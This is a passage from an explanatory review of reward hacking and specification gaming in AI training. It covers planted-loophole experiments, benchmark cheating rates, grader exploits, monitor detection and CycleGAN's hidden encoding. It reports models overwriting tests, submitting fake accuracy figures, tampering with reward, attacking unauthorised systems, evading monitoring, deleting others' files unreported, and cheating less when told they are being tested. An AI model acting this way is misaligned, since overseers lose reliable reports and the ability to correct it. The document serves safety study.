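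In one traffic task, the agent drove a car waiting to join a motorway. The flawed reward was the average speed of all the cars, while the true reward depended on average journey time. Agents with small networks merged, but those with larger networks stopped on the slip road, and the true reward fell abruptly.

A made-up example shows why stopping can pay. Suppose 30 cars are travelling at 25 metres per second and have to slow to 24 to let one more in. If the last car merges, all 31 cars average 24. If it stays where it is, the average is

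(30 × 25 + 0) / 31 ≈ 24.2

so the flawed reward is slightly higher, although one driver never gets home.

A sudden change like this can happen when two very different behaviours earn nearly the same reward, because a small difference in what the network can learn may determine which one it adopts. A developer who had tested only the small networks would have had no warning. But Pan and colleagues chose rewards they knew to be flawed, so their results show how scale can affect behaviour once a loophole exists but don't measure how often loopholes occur.

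Language models now show similar results. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes a 2026 study that trained models on four games with planted loopholes. In one game, models graded their own answers and rarely faced an audit. In another, they could edit the score field in their submission. The models exploited the loopholes more often as they became more capable, even while their real performance improved.

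The exploits arose in ways that fit local search. In the self-grading game, models found the exploit by chance, and reward then amplified it. In a text-summarising game, the reward measured word overlap, so it favoured the exploit from the start.

### Eighty environments with known loopholes

In 2026 Anthropic left loopholes open on purpose in a much larger run. It used large-scale reinforcement learning to train an Opus-class model on 80 production environments that it knew to be exploitable. Each environment was a set of tasks with its own grader. The researchers wanted to see what a real training run might produce if Anthropic had not put significant effort into preventing and detecting reward hacking.

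The resulting model, Hacker-Opus, learned to exploit its training environments and also behaved worse outside them. In simulations of recent security incidents, it attacked computer systems it had no permission to access to get the answers to a test. It was willing to tamper with its own reward function, gave dangerous advice to satisfy a grader, and tried to get around monitoring that hindered cheating. The checkpoint it was trained from never made an unauthorised attack.

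Anthropic found no evidence that Hacker-Opus tried to preserve itself, sabotaged research or sought reward beyond the task in hand. It appeared well behaved when a test had no clear grader or offered no reward for misbehaving. The researchers concluded that the problem would have been very hard to detect with ordinary behavioural tests.

This result is relevant to the dispute about motive. Turner had argued that training would not normally produce an agent that prefers reward to doing the task. Within a single task, Hacker-Opus comes close to being such an agent, since its written reasoning showed a strong desire to satisfy the grader or get a high score. But Anthropic chose the environments because they were exploitable, so the experiment provides little evidence about what training normally produces.

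For the same reason, it can't show how often a large run finds loopholes that nobody has noticed. It does show that such loopholes are not rare, since Anthropic found 80 exploitable environments among those it had built for real training. Knowing what share of all its environments these made up would be more informative.

The comparison with the starting checkpoint shows that the training changed the model's behaviour, but part of the change could have come from the amount of reinforcement learning rather than from the loopholes. Comparing the model with one trained for equally long with the loopholes closed would separate the two effects. Anthropic concludes only that reward hacking is a plausible risk factor behind the real incidents.

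Closing a known loophole during a run may not be enough either. While training Qwen3-Coder-Next (2026), a model for software tasks, Alibaba's Qwen team blocked some of the commands that agents were using to cheat, but the agents tried other ways to cheat. Some of the patches in Lyu and colleagues' mathematics experiment had a similar result. An agent with a command line probably has more substitutes, because several programs can often do the same job.

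### Models before and after reinforcement learning

Comparing finished models that share a base model can also show what reinforcement learning does. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compared DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, both built on the same 671-billion-parameter base model. DeepSeek trained V3 further, mainly on examples, and made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

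The benchmark gives agents jobs such as analysing logs or building a small machine-learning pipeline. Each job can be done honestly but also has a shortcut. In one run, R1-Zero read the program that would check its submission and saw that the program never opened the trained model. It then submitted an empty model file with invented accuracy figures. In another job, OpenAI's o3 copied the answers from a file that belonged to the grader. This took two tool calls, compared with about eight for the honest method.

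V3 exploited 0.6% of tasks and R1-Zero 13.9%. These rates match 1 and 25 out of 180 tasks, the total per model if each task in a chain of linked tasks is counted separately. If those counts are right, V3's rate rests on a single exploit, so the exact ratio means little, but chance alone is a poor explanation for a gap of 25 to 1.

The gap still doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Thaman points out that the two models differ in everything DeepSeek did after the shared base, so R1-Zero may have exploited more partly because it never had supervised training in how people expect a model to behave.

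Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, made the comparison with four pairs of models. In each pair, developers had produced the second model by training the first to reason, using reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and sometimes other tasks. They tested the models in eight settings, five of which involved no coding. In one, a model had to summarise a set of articles, but one file was empty, and the model could get full marks by making up a summary for it. In another, the model could reach a sales quota only by recording an invalid sale.

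In all four pairs, the second model gamed the specification more often than the first, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The smallest increase was for the OLMo pair, whose first model had already learned to imitate the reasoning of models trained by reinforcement learning. Averaged over the pairs, the rate rose by 301% in coding settings and 43% in the others. One would expect this difference if models had practised exploiting coding tasks during training, although they could also have generalised from honest reasoning.

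Some of the increase comes from models being more able to cheat, rather than more inclined to. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that the earlier models sometimes made too little progress in the more complicated settings to have a chance to cheat. Reinforcement learning can therefore raise the rate of cheating just by making a model competent enough to reach the loophole.

The study also included DeepSeek-V3, but compared it with R1, which had more supervised training than R1-Zero. R1's rate was 56% higher than V3's, whereas the gap in Thaman's benchmark was more than twentyfold. The tests differ too much to compare directly, but the contrast supports the suspicion that R1-Zero's lack of supervised training contributed to its high rate.

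Increasing a trained model's reasoning effort had a weaker effect on exploitation than training it to reason. All six models tested at both low and high effort exploited more at high effort, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. Every model had at least one setting in which more effort reduced exploitation. The two Claude models had their highest or joint-highest exploitation rates with no reasoning, so run-time search can't explain all of their exploitation.

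### Weak and strong graders

The quality of the grader can matter more than the size of the model. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions. Each question came with a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, and another language model, the verifier, decided which criteria the answer met.

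The researchers checked two verifiers against a panel of three stronger models. The weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 83% of decisions about medical criteria and 76% about science. The strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% in each subject.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria the verifier had newly credited. They counted a credit as wrong if all three panel members rejected it. The table shows the share of new credits that were wrong.

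| Verifier | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

A rising share does not by itself mean more exploitation. Suppose 100 new credits include 39 wrong ones. If wrong credits stay at 39 while correct ones fall from 61 to 21, the wrong share becomes

39 / (39 + 21) = 65%

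because the model has run out of honest improvements. But performance on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, shows that something did go wrong. With the weak verifier, the model's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong verifier, it was still improving at the end.

Larger models exploited the weak verifier no more than smaller ones did. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical experiment with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share of wrong credits again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. No sudden change like the one in the traffic simulation occurred over this range of sizes, possibly because the weak verifier's mistakes were easy enough for even the smallest model to exploit.

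The kinds of mistakes also stayed much the same throughout training. A verifier might accept an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion, give credit for a claim the answer only implied, or accept an answer that mentioned the right topic without making the right statement. These three types occurred in nearly the same proportions with both verifiers, but the weak verifier made about seven times as many mistakes. Training therefore exploited nearby loopholes more heavily instead of finding new kinds.

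A strong verifier applied the rubric well but didn't solve every problem, because the rubric itself had a loophole. Most of its criteria rewarded an answer for including something, and few penalised errors or padding. Training made the answers more complete but less accurate, relevant and concise. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, but the same kind of judges without it preferred the original.

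### Newer models that cheat less

In these experiments, the researchers held the loopholes fixed while training continued. Developers don't hold them fixed between product releases, and some of their newest models cheat less than older or rival ones. The benchmark *SpecBench* found lower rates of reward hacking in more capable models.

The largest differences come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the source of the December 2026 results for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The tracker's cheating test covers 20 models. GPT-6.2 Sol, which is cheaper than Astra, cheated in 1.1% of runs, close to Astra's 0.8%. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the results, OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest cheating rates. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated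 in 4.1% of runs, and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%.

This ranking mostly compares developers rather than generations. All of these models are recent, so two companies' low rates don't show that their older models did worse. The Google models come closer to a comparison over time. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6% and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. But Google sells models of different sizes within each generation, so differences in size may explain part of the fall.

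Gray Swan's definition of cheating is also broader than exploiting a grader. In an example from Faisal, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. A model could improve on such scenarios by becoming more careful with other people's property, without becoming less likely to exploit a grader.

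Results for successive Anthropic models are mixed. The table combines Cursor's measurements on SWE-bench Pro, figures from *Reward Hacking* (a set of notes on an Anthropic system card), and an experiment from *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026). All figures except Cursor's are rates of cheating.

| Test | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Points lost on SWE-bench Pro with leaks closed | Opus 4.6: under 1 | Opus 4.8: 14.1 |
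| Impossible coding tasks | Opus 4.6: 45.0% | Mythos Preview: 37.5% |
| Same tasks, with an instruction not to hack | Opus 4.6: 37.5% | Mythos Preview: 20.0% |
| Impossible tasks on a computer desktop | Opus 4.6: 24.0% | Mythos Preview: 13.3% |
| Same tasks, with an instruction not to hack | Opus 4.6: 31.6% | Mythos Preview: 3.8% |
| One environment with a planted shortcut | Fable 5.1: 57% | Fable 5.2: 34% |
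| Same environment, described as a test of behaviour | Fable 5.1: 53% | Fable 5.2: 7% |

The impossible tasks are especially informative because skill can't help a model complete them. On ordinary tasks, a more capable model may cheat less simply because it can do the work, as with Qwen3-235B-Thinking on the text racetrack. Mythos Preview was more capable than Opus 4.6 and cheated less on the impossible tasks, so it was probably less inclined to cheat. It also responded much more strongly to an instruction not to cheat.

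Cursor, by contrast, concluded that reward hacking was far more common in newer, more sophisticated models. It did not see the same rise in GPT models, which generally lost fewer points when it closed the leaks. One possible explanation for the difference from the impossible-task results is that an agent may not treat looking up a published fix as cheating, so training against obvious cheating would do little to prevent such lookups.

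The Fable results raise a different doubt about the falling rates, which may partly reflect models cheating less when they know they are being tested. Across a set of environments with planted shortcuts, peralice found that Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%, although Gray Swan measured the same rate for both models. peralice then took one environment in which Fable 5.2 cheated and added a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed.

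A model that cheats less when told it is being watched may also cheat less when it guesses that it is. Fable 5.2's low rates of cheating on obvious traps would then be a poor guide to its behaviour in ordinary work. When peralice gave the model a programming task with real flaws in its grading, it exploited them. But peralice did this work in a couple of days and describes the findings as very tentative, and the large drop in cheating comes from a single environment.

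### How rates can fall while ability rises

To cheat on a task, a model has to find an exploit and then use it. Suppose an older model finds an exploit in 40% of its attempts and uses half of those it finds, so it cheats in 20% of attempts. If a newer model finds exploits in 80% of attempts but uses only a twentieth of them, it cheats in 4%. The newer model cheats less often even though it finds exploits twice as often.

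A developer can reduce a model's opportunity to exploit a task or its inclination to do so. Thaman tested the first approach by making the benchmark's environments harder to exploit, such as by removing the agent's access to the grader's files. This cut the exploitation rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The agents completed just as many tasks as before. Making the same changes in training environments would also prevent reward from reinforcing the exploits.

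Reducing the inclination requires training to punish exploits at least some of the time. Suppose a successful answer earns a reward of 1 and a failed one earns 0. An exploit also earns 1 unless the developer catches it, in which case it earns −c. If the developer catches a share d of exploits, their average reward is

(1 − d) − cd

GRPO compares this with V, the average reward of the model's answers to the same problem. An exploit becomes less common if it does worse than that average, which happens when

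d > (1 − V) / (1 + c)

With a penalty of 1, a developer has to catch more than 40% of exploits to train them out on problems where the average reward is 0.2, but only more than 10% where it is 0.8. A more capable model solves more problems honestly, so a developer can train it out of cheating on most of them even with a mediocre detector. On the problems it still can't solve, cheating may continue to earn more reward than honest attempts.

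This fits Thaman's finding that models with almost no exploits on the standard tasks had higher rates on harder versions. A low rate on tasks that a model finds manageable is therefore weak evidence about its rate on tasks at the edge of its ability, which are also the ones developers most want to train it on. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate on the standard tasks, at 0%, but if it also attempted 180 of them, that result is consistent with a true rate of up to about 2%.

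The calculation treats all exploits as equally easy to catch, but some will be harder. Training discourages the exploits the detector catches and may keep rewarding the rest, much as Ofria's filter left alive the organisms that could pass its test. The measured rate could fall sharply while the remaining exploits became harder to detect.

Both leading developers attribute their improvements to changes in training. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated at a record rate in METR's tests, and cites changes ranging from pre-training data to the grading used in reinforcement learning. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour than Sol did. These flags cover more than reward hacking, and because OpenAI changed several parts of training at once, the results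 don't show which change mattered. Such training also depends on detecting misbehaviour, which OpenAI could already do to some extent. The Decoder notes that METR praised the company for catching Sol's cheating through its own monitoring.

Anthropic gives a similar explanation for a related problem. Several of its models broke into real systems during security tests, although its checks before release had not revealed that they were capable of such serious misbehavior. Anthropic then looked for biased reasoning, such as explaining away evidence that a target was real, and found that it had become less common in successive production models. Its hypothesis, for which it reports some evidence, is that updated environments for reinforcement learning and alignment training caused the decline.

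A developer who uses an older model to write training data for a newer one may pass on exploits that the newer model's own environments no longer reward. In the study that IBM Research describes, learning one exploit helped models discover others sooner, and a model trained on the output of one that had learned to cheat also cheated more. The o4-mini solutions in Khalifa and colleagues' experiment passed on cheating in the same way, by accident.

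## How the record was collected and what it can show

The best-known cases of specification gaming come from a few lists whose makers wanted good examples, not a representative sample of training runs. The lists are useful evidence that local search can find loopholes, but poor evidence of how often it does.

### How the lists were made

Krakovna's *Specification gaming examples in AI* merged several earlier lists and invited readers to submit more cases through a form. It had 30 examples when it appeared in April 2018 and about 50 by the start of 2020. In April 2020, Krakovna and colleagues reported around 60. A saved copy whose newest source dates from 2021 has 62 entries.

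These entries don't correspond one-to-one with runs or exploits. The Q\*bert bug has one entry, although two of the three runs never found it. Hide-and-seek has one entry for four exploits. In another entry, computer-controlled ships in the video game Elite Dangerous acquired extremely powerful weapons, but it is doubtful that any search found these, because the apparent cause was a networking fault that merged the statistics of different weapons.

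Krakovna included only clear hacks, which keeps the examples convincing. But this leaves out runs like the one in which the submarine never learned to surface, and those runs are evidence of what local search misses.

Lehman and colleagues gathered their stories through a call on digital evolution mailing lists, and described the 32 they chose as "greatest hits". They sorted these into four groups, only two of which, on badly chosen scores and exploited bugs, are mainly about loopholes. The other two cover results that exceeded expectations or resembled something in nature.

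*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is a sequel with 26 stories from across machine learning, 16 of them new. Krakovna and Lehman were among its authors. In their call for stories, the team asked for cases in which AI had surprised its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe", and their first example was hacking a reward function. They also wrote to researchers they thought had a suitable story, including some who had told them one over drinks at a conference. The stories are therefore nothing like a random sample, though this was a sensible way to collect them.

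The lists also overlap, so adding up their totals would count some events twice. Fourteen of the 62 entries in the saved copy of Krakovna's list came from Lehman and colleagues' collection. At least five of the 26 stories in the sequel, including the circling boat and the box-surfing seekers, were already on Krakovna's list.

### What the lists leave out

Researchers whose training runs go as planned have no story to submit, and editors prefer strange stories. Both effects make exploits look more common than they are.

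Other omissions make exploits look rarer, starting with the exploits that nobody noticed. METR (2025) tested language models as monitors for reward hacking and deliberate underperformance. When the monitors wrongly flagged 5% of the runs that contained neither behaviour, the best caught around 80% to 90% of the runs that did contain one. Suppose 20 of 1,000 runs contain an exploit. A monitor that catches 85% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will flag 17 runs with exploits and 49 without. Someone then has to read 66 records to confirm 17 exploits, and three remain undetected. METR could test the monitors only on behaviour that somebody had already recognised and labelled, so they may do worse on unfamiliar exploits.

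Researchers also fix many exploits without writing about them. Lehman and colleagues point out that papers conventionally report the final, successful experiments as if there had been no others. *Maco-RL* (2026), a paper about training agents on many kinds of task, describes exploits in an appendix. During early training and evaluation, models retrieved fixes from the stored history of software projects and copied finished code from leftover build folders. The researchers deleted the leaked material and protected the test files. The appendix doesn't give the number of runs affected, and such routine exploits are unlikely to be included in lists of surprising examples.

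So the omissions push in both directions, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

### Three claims that need different evidence

A single well-documented case is enough to show that local search can find loopholes. A list of successes, however long, can't show that it often finds them or that it finds most of those that exist. To show that it often finds them, someone has to count the runs in which there was a loophole to find. The claim that it finds most of them requires a count of all the loopholes, including those that no run has ever used.

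A collection of stories does not establish that a behaviour is common, but the people who compile the lists have sometimes said that it is. Krakovna and colleagues called these behaviours "common" in the same sentence that gave their total of around 60. Dharna and colleagues wrote that their stories show unexpected behaviour to be "commonplace in modern AI". Both statements may well be true.

A small calculation shows how much depends on the missing numbers. Let N be the number of runs that contained a loophole, d the share of those runs that found one, and w the share of discoveries that somebody noticed and reported. Then

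reported cases = N × d × w

The table shows what d would have to be to produce 60 reported cases.

| Runs with a loophole | All discoveries reported | One in ten reported | One in a hundred reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 10% | 100% | Impossible |
| 6,000 | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| 600,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

The 60 cases cannot show how often local search finds a loophole, because they are consistent with it finding one in every run or in one run out of ten thousand. Even accounts of large projects seldom give enough information for a rough estimate. For example, the developers of The AI Scientist, a system that automates machine-learning research, told Dharna and colleagues that it wrote hundreds of papers in a week and "occasionally" tried to get around its time limit, but the rate cannot be calculated without a count of those attempts.

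The share of runs that find a loophole also doesn't show how many of the loopholes were found. If an environment has 50 loopholes and every run exploits the same one, 98% of the loopholes go unused even though every run found one. In the mathematics experiment by Lyu and colleagues, at least one pattern of empty answer took over in 12 of the 33 runs with planted patterns (36%). Each of those 33 runs had 14 patterns, so there were 462 chances for a pattern to take over, and this happened only 14 times (3%).

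That 3% is too low, because the judges rejected many of the patterns almost every time. A fairer comparison is limited to hard problems and to patterns with at least the lowest exposure that ever led to a takeover. Of these 24 patterns, 14 took over. Nine of the other ten were in runs where a pattern with higher exposure took over instead. Finding one loophole can therefore keep a run from using another, at least for a while.

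### What controlled experiments add

In a deliberate experiment, researchers can count the runs in which nothing happened. The table combines experiments described earlier with two accidental cases. The intervals show the underlying rates consistent with each count, assuming the runs are independent repeats. This assumption is only roughly true because some rows combine different models or judges.

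| Setting | Loophole | Runs that learned to exploit it | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwritable test function, hard problems | Planted | 10 of 10 | 69–100% |
| Overwritable test function, easier problems | Planted | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| Number puzzles with an editable test | Planted | 2 of 8 | 3–65% |
| Fallible judges, hard mathematics problems | Judges' own flaws, with exploits planted in the policy | 12 of 18 | 41–87% |
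| Fallible judges, easy mathematics problems | Judges' own flaws, with exploits planted in the policy | 0 of 9 | 0–34% |
| Judge giving pass or fail, mathematics problems | Not planted | 5 of 10 | 19–81% |
| Sweep of question-answering runs | Not planted | 1 of 16 | 0.2–30% |

(The rows for fallible judges leave out the runs with a judge that almost never accepted an empty answer, because those runs had practically no loophole.)

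*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty verifiers, reports the five collapses in ten runs. The policy found the judge's flaw on its own, and most of the collapsed runs settled on empty answers within about 170 steps.

*When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) describes a sweep of 16 runs with various models and reward mixtures. In one run, Qwen3-4B showed nothing unusual for about 400 steps. Within the next few hundred steps, the share of its answers on a separate test that the judge marked correct jumped from about 5% to about 95%.

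One in 16 may overstate how often such accidents happen, even though it counts the uneventful runs, because there would have been no case study if all 16 had been uneventful. Suppose such accidents happen in 1% of runs. About 85% of 16-run sweeps would have none, and nobody would write about them. The other 15% would each have at least one, so a reader who saw only those sweeps would put the rate at 6% or more.

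Experiments with planted loopholes have their own selection problem, because most researchers who plant a loophole want the model to find it. EleutherAI dropped Llama models because they were worse at finding exploits when asked to, and later replaced Qwen with the more hack-prone GPT-OSS. That was reasonable for a group that needed examples of hacking to study, but its later results come from a model chosen for its tendency to hack. Other researchers made hacking more likely by removing the easiest problems or, like Lyu and colleagues, by planting exploits in the policy.

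A null result can also be misleading. *Checking the Checkers* describes a "rebound" in experiments where the policy could modify its verifier. Early hacking attempts failed and then stopped, but later attempts succeeded. A researcher who ended the run before the attempts resumed would have recorded a null result. EleutherAI's first experiment can't go in the table because its number of runs is unknown.

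### Comparing the three hypotheses

The hypotheses were that local search rarely finds loopholes, that it finds loopholes close to what the policy already does, and that it finds almost any loophole that exists. The lists can't help us choose between these hypotheses because, if enough runs have been done worldwide, 60 reported cases are about equally likely under all three.

The counted runs are more informative, but the hypotheses need numbers before anyone can test them. Suppose that "rarely" means that 10% of runs find an easy planted loophole, and "almost any" means that 95% do. The hypothesis about nearness allows the rate to differ from one setting to another, so suppose it treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely in each setting. If each run has the same chance p of finding the loophole, the probability that exactly k of n runs find it is

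C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. If every value of p is equally likely, this averages out to 1/(n + 1) for any k. The hypothesis about nearness therefore pays a price for being flexible, since it never makes any particular count very likely.

| Result | Rarely (10%) | Depends on nearness (any rate) | Almost any (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test function, hard problems: 10 of 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 11 | 60% |
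| Test function, easier problems: 6 of 10 | 1 in 7,000 | 1 in 11 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Fallible judges, easy problems: 0 of 9 | 39% | 1 in 10 | 1 in 500 billion |

Each fixed rate fits one result well and another badly. When a fixed rate fits a result well, it fits better than the flexible hypothesis, but only the flexible hypothesis fits all three results tolerably. Other reasonable values for "rarely" and "almost any" would change the numbers, but each fixed rate would still fit at least one result badly.

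This shows that the rate varies between settings, but not that nearness is the reason. Lyu and colleagues tested that more directly by keeping the loophole fixed and changing only the starting policy, using one of their most easily fooled judges on hard problems. A pattern took over in all three runs with planted patterns and in none of the three without them. If planting had made no difference, three takeovers among the six runs would all have fallen in the planted runs one time in 20. This is modest evidence by itself, but it agrees with their success in predicting which pattern would take over first.

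The easy problems count against the simplest version of the nearness hypothesis, because honest answers still prevailed over nearby exploits. *Checking the Checkers* mentions a similar case, in which a flaw worked only half the time and never earned enough reward for the policy to exploit it.

Weaker versions of the other hypotheses are still possible. Local search might rarely find the accidental flaws in ordinary training if most of them are harder to reach than the planted loopholes. It might also find almost every loophole in longer experiments, although doubling the length of the runs on easier coding problems made little difference.

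Testing the claim about ordinary training requires loopholes that nobody planted and a commitment to publish the results either way. Zhang's study came closest, because Zhang registered the design in advance and used faults already in a standard set of programming tests. The share of suspect programs did not grow, but the study covered only one such set. A developer could go further by auditing a random sample of its own training environments and publishing the number exploited, even if it is zero.

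## What made the exploits reachable, and what changes in a larger run

Systems learned some loopholes in every training run and others in none. Five features help explain why: how often the starting system produced the exploit, how reliably it earned reward, whether partial versions also earned reward, how many tasks it worked on, and how hard it was to succeed without the exploit.

| Exploit | Starting rate | How often rewarded | Did partial versions pay? | Where it worked | Honest success | Learned? |
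|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program repairs that delete code | Unknown, but one edit away | Always | Rarely | One program at a time | Very rare | In most reported repairs |
| Boat circling a lagoon | Unknown | Always | Yes | One game | Unknown | Yes, number of runs unknown |
| Q*bert bug | Unknown, probably tiny | 8 of 30 games after training | No, but finishing the level did | One game | First level within reach | 1 of 3 runs |
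| Box surfing | Practically zero | Unknown | No, but dragging and climbing did | Many random layouts | Hard once the ramps were locked | After 380 million games |
| Overwriting `run_tests()` | 0.09%, including attempts | Usually | No | Every problem | About 20% | 10 of 10 runs |
| EleutherAI's 26 loopholes | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | About 1 problem in 26 each | Unknown, probably rare | Barely |
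| Empty answers to mathematics problems | About 1–4%, planted | Often | No | Wherever the judge erred | 17% (hard), 76% (easy) | 12 of 18 hard runs, 0 of 9 easy |
| Cheating on number puzzles | Unknown | Always | No | Every puzzle | Unknown | 2 of 8 models |
| The word "Tuesday" in a story | 0.16% | Always | No | Every story | No stated requirements | Almost half of stories by step 100 |

The column of starting rates has the most gaps, and these rates matter most for exploits that earn no reward until they are complete. Where researchers measured the rate or planted the exploit themselves, the exploits learned in training started at about 0.1% or more. The Q*bert bug and box surfing probably started far lower, but those agents had already been trained by reward to do most of what the exploits required. None of the nine is a long exploit that started out rare and whose parts earned no reward.

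Harder tasks can increase or reduce cheating, and they increase it only if the exploit itself stays easy. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes tests of five models on Wordle, the Tower of Hanoi and the 15-puzzle, each at five levels of difficulty. The models could cheat by finding a hidden solution or using a bug in the game. For most models and games, the rate of cheating rose steadily with difficulty. But the models that Khalifa and colleagues had trained on number puzzles cheated less on LeetCode problems than on the easier HumanEval ones, probably because cheating was harder on LeetCode.

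### Why one coding loophole was learned and 26 barely were

EleutherAI's failure to produce hacking may be the more typical result. Wong and colleagues point out that earlier testbeds were either closed to outsiders or used prompting, fine-tuning or length penalties to get models to hack. So part of what needs explaining is why `run_tests()` was so easy to exploit.

The most likely explanation is that every problem contained the loophole, while EleutherAI spread its loopholes thinly regardless of its other settings. At the 0.03% rate that EleutherAI later measured for GPT-OSS 20B, a run of 200 steps with 256 rollouts each would contain about 15 exploits, divided among many types. The untrained Qwen3-4B would produce about 46 hacks and attempts in a run of the same length, all using the same trick.

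When an exploit works on only a few problems, training on the others may also discourage it. In the rough formula from the multiplication experiment, the push on a wrong answer is proportional to u − V, where u is the share of prompts that accept the answer and V is the pass rate. With a pass rate of 20%, u − V is +0.8 for a trick that works on every problem and about −0.16 for one that works on only one problem in 26.

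EleutherAI's hints should have weakened this effect by steering the model to use each trick on the problems where it worked. Li and colleagues saw something similar in their main experiment. When one prompt in 16 accepted a wrong answer, about 23% of the model's use of that answer fell on those prompts. With a pass rate of 20%, training would slightly reinforce the wrong answer at first, then discourage it as the model improved.

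EleutherAI's faulty verifiers also accepted broken programs that were honest attempts at the problem. Deliberate exploits had to compete with these programs, and this may have got in the way of the exploits. The LeetCode problems, by contrast, typically had dozens of tests each, so few broken programs passed by luck.

A low learning rate could have produced the same null result by itself. Deng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on the `run_tests()` loophole ten times at a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 7 × 10⁻⁵. If hacks never reached half of the answers in a run, they recorded its last step as the onset. For this setting, both the simulator and the comparison with other real runs had zero error, which makes sense only if nearly all the runs ended without hacks reaching that threshold. But EleutherAI tried several settings, so this explanation would require the learning rate to have been too low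 in all of them.

The choice of model explains less, since Qwen3-4B belongs to a family that EleutherAI found did not readily hack. Difficulty should, if anything, have helped EleutherAI's exploits.

Researchers could decide between these explanations by training Qwen3-4B, with the original settings, on two versions of the LeetCode problems. One version would spread 26 different loopholes over the problems. The other would have the `run_tests()` loophole on only one problem in 26, with the rest secured. Researchers would also have to fine-tune the model beforehand so that it started out exploiting every loophole at the same rate. Otherwise, a difference in starting rates could explain any result.

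If the model fails to learn the single loophole once it is rare, rarity alone is enough to explain the contrast. If it learns that loophole but not the 26, the obstacle is their variety. If it learns both, the cause lies in EleutherAI's model, problems or settings. According to *Steering RL Training*, a 200-step run took about three hours on four GPUs, so ten runs of each version would take about 60 hours on one four-GPU machine.

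### An exploit that training never had to sample

Evolution and policy-gradient training have to try something before the score can reinforce it. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) describes an exploit that training reached more directly.

CycleGAN is a system for translating between two kinds of image. The researchers trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network, F, turns a photograph x into a map, and another, G, turns a map into a photograph. Two more networks, known as discriminators, penalise images that don't look like real maps or photographs. Training also penalises a photograph that comes back changed from the round trip:

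‖G(F(x)) − x‖

with a matching penalty for maps. The hope was that F would keep the information in the visible content of the map. But a map leaves out a great deal, such as the colours of roofs and the positions of trees, so an honest translation can't be reversed exactly.

G still reversed it almost exactly. In one case it restored a pattern of black dots on a white roof, although that part of the map looked solid grey. F had encoded the missing details in variations too faint to see. When Chu and colleagues added noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256 to the map, the reconstruction changed nearly as much as it did with any larger amount of noise. Saving the map as a compressed JPEG destroyed the reconstruction.

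A toy version shows how training got there. Suppose F adds a detail x to the map at strength s, and G multiplies whatever it finds there by w. The squared error of the round trip is

x²(1 − ws)²

and its slopes with respect to s and w are

−2x²w(1 − ws) and −2x²s(1 − ws)

If s and w start at small positive values, increasing either one reduces the error and makes the slope for the other steeper. The error reaches zero when ws = 1. Since the discriminators keep s small, w has to be large. If s is 0.01, w must be 100, so noise of 0.01 in the map changes the photograph by 1. This would explain why such faint noise did so much damage.

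Chu and colleagues compared this with an adversarial attack, which alters an input slightly to make a network produce a chosen output. By following the gradient, they could make G produce any photograph they liked from almost any map, with changes to the map too small to see. The changes needed shrank as CycleGAN trained, which suggests that G was becoming easier to attack as F learned to attack it.

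This was still local search, because every step used only the slope at the current point. An untrained network would not have produced a working hidden code by chance, so counting exploits in its output before training would have given no warning. The slope was available because the training code could differentiate through G. A verifier for a language model usually returns only a score, which provides no information about an exploit until the model tries it. Developers lose that protection if they differentiate through a learned grader, because the slope can then lead training toward exploits the model has never tried.

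### How many rewarded exploits a takeover needs

Lyu and colleagues checked their set-up with a judge rigged to accept any answer that lacked a boxed result. The policy began exploiting it at step 150, after about 300 accepted answers. If 300 is always enough, a run can learn an exploit that is rewarded in at least

300 / (total rollouts)

of its attempts. Their runs had 76,800 rollouts, which gives about 0.4%. A run of 100 million rollouts would need only 0.0003%.

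Other experiments suggest a number much smaller than 300. The last column of the table multiplies the starting rate by the number of rollouts up to the takeover to give the expected number of rewarded exploits if the rate had never risen.

| Exploit | Rollouts per step | Learning rate | Starting rate | Steps to takeover | Expected exploits at the starting rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
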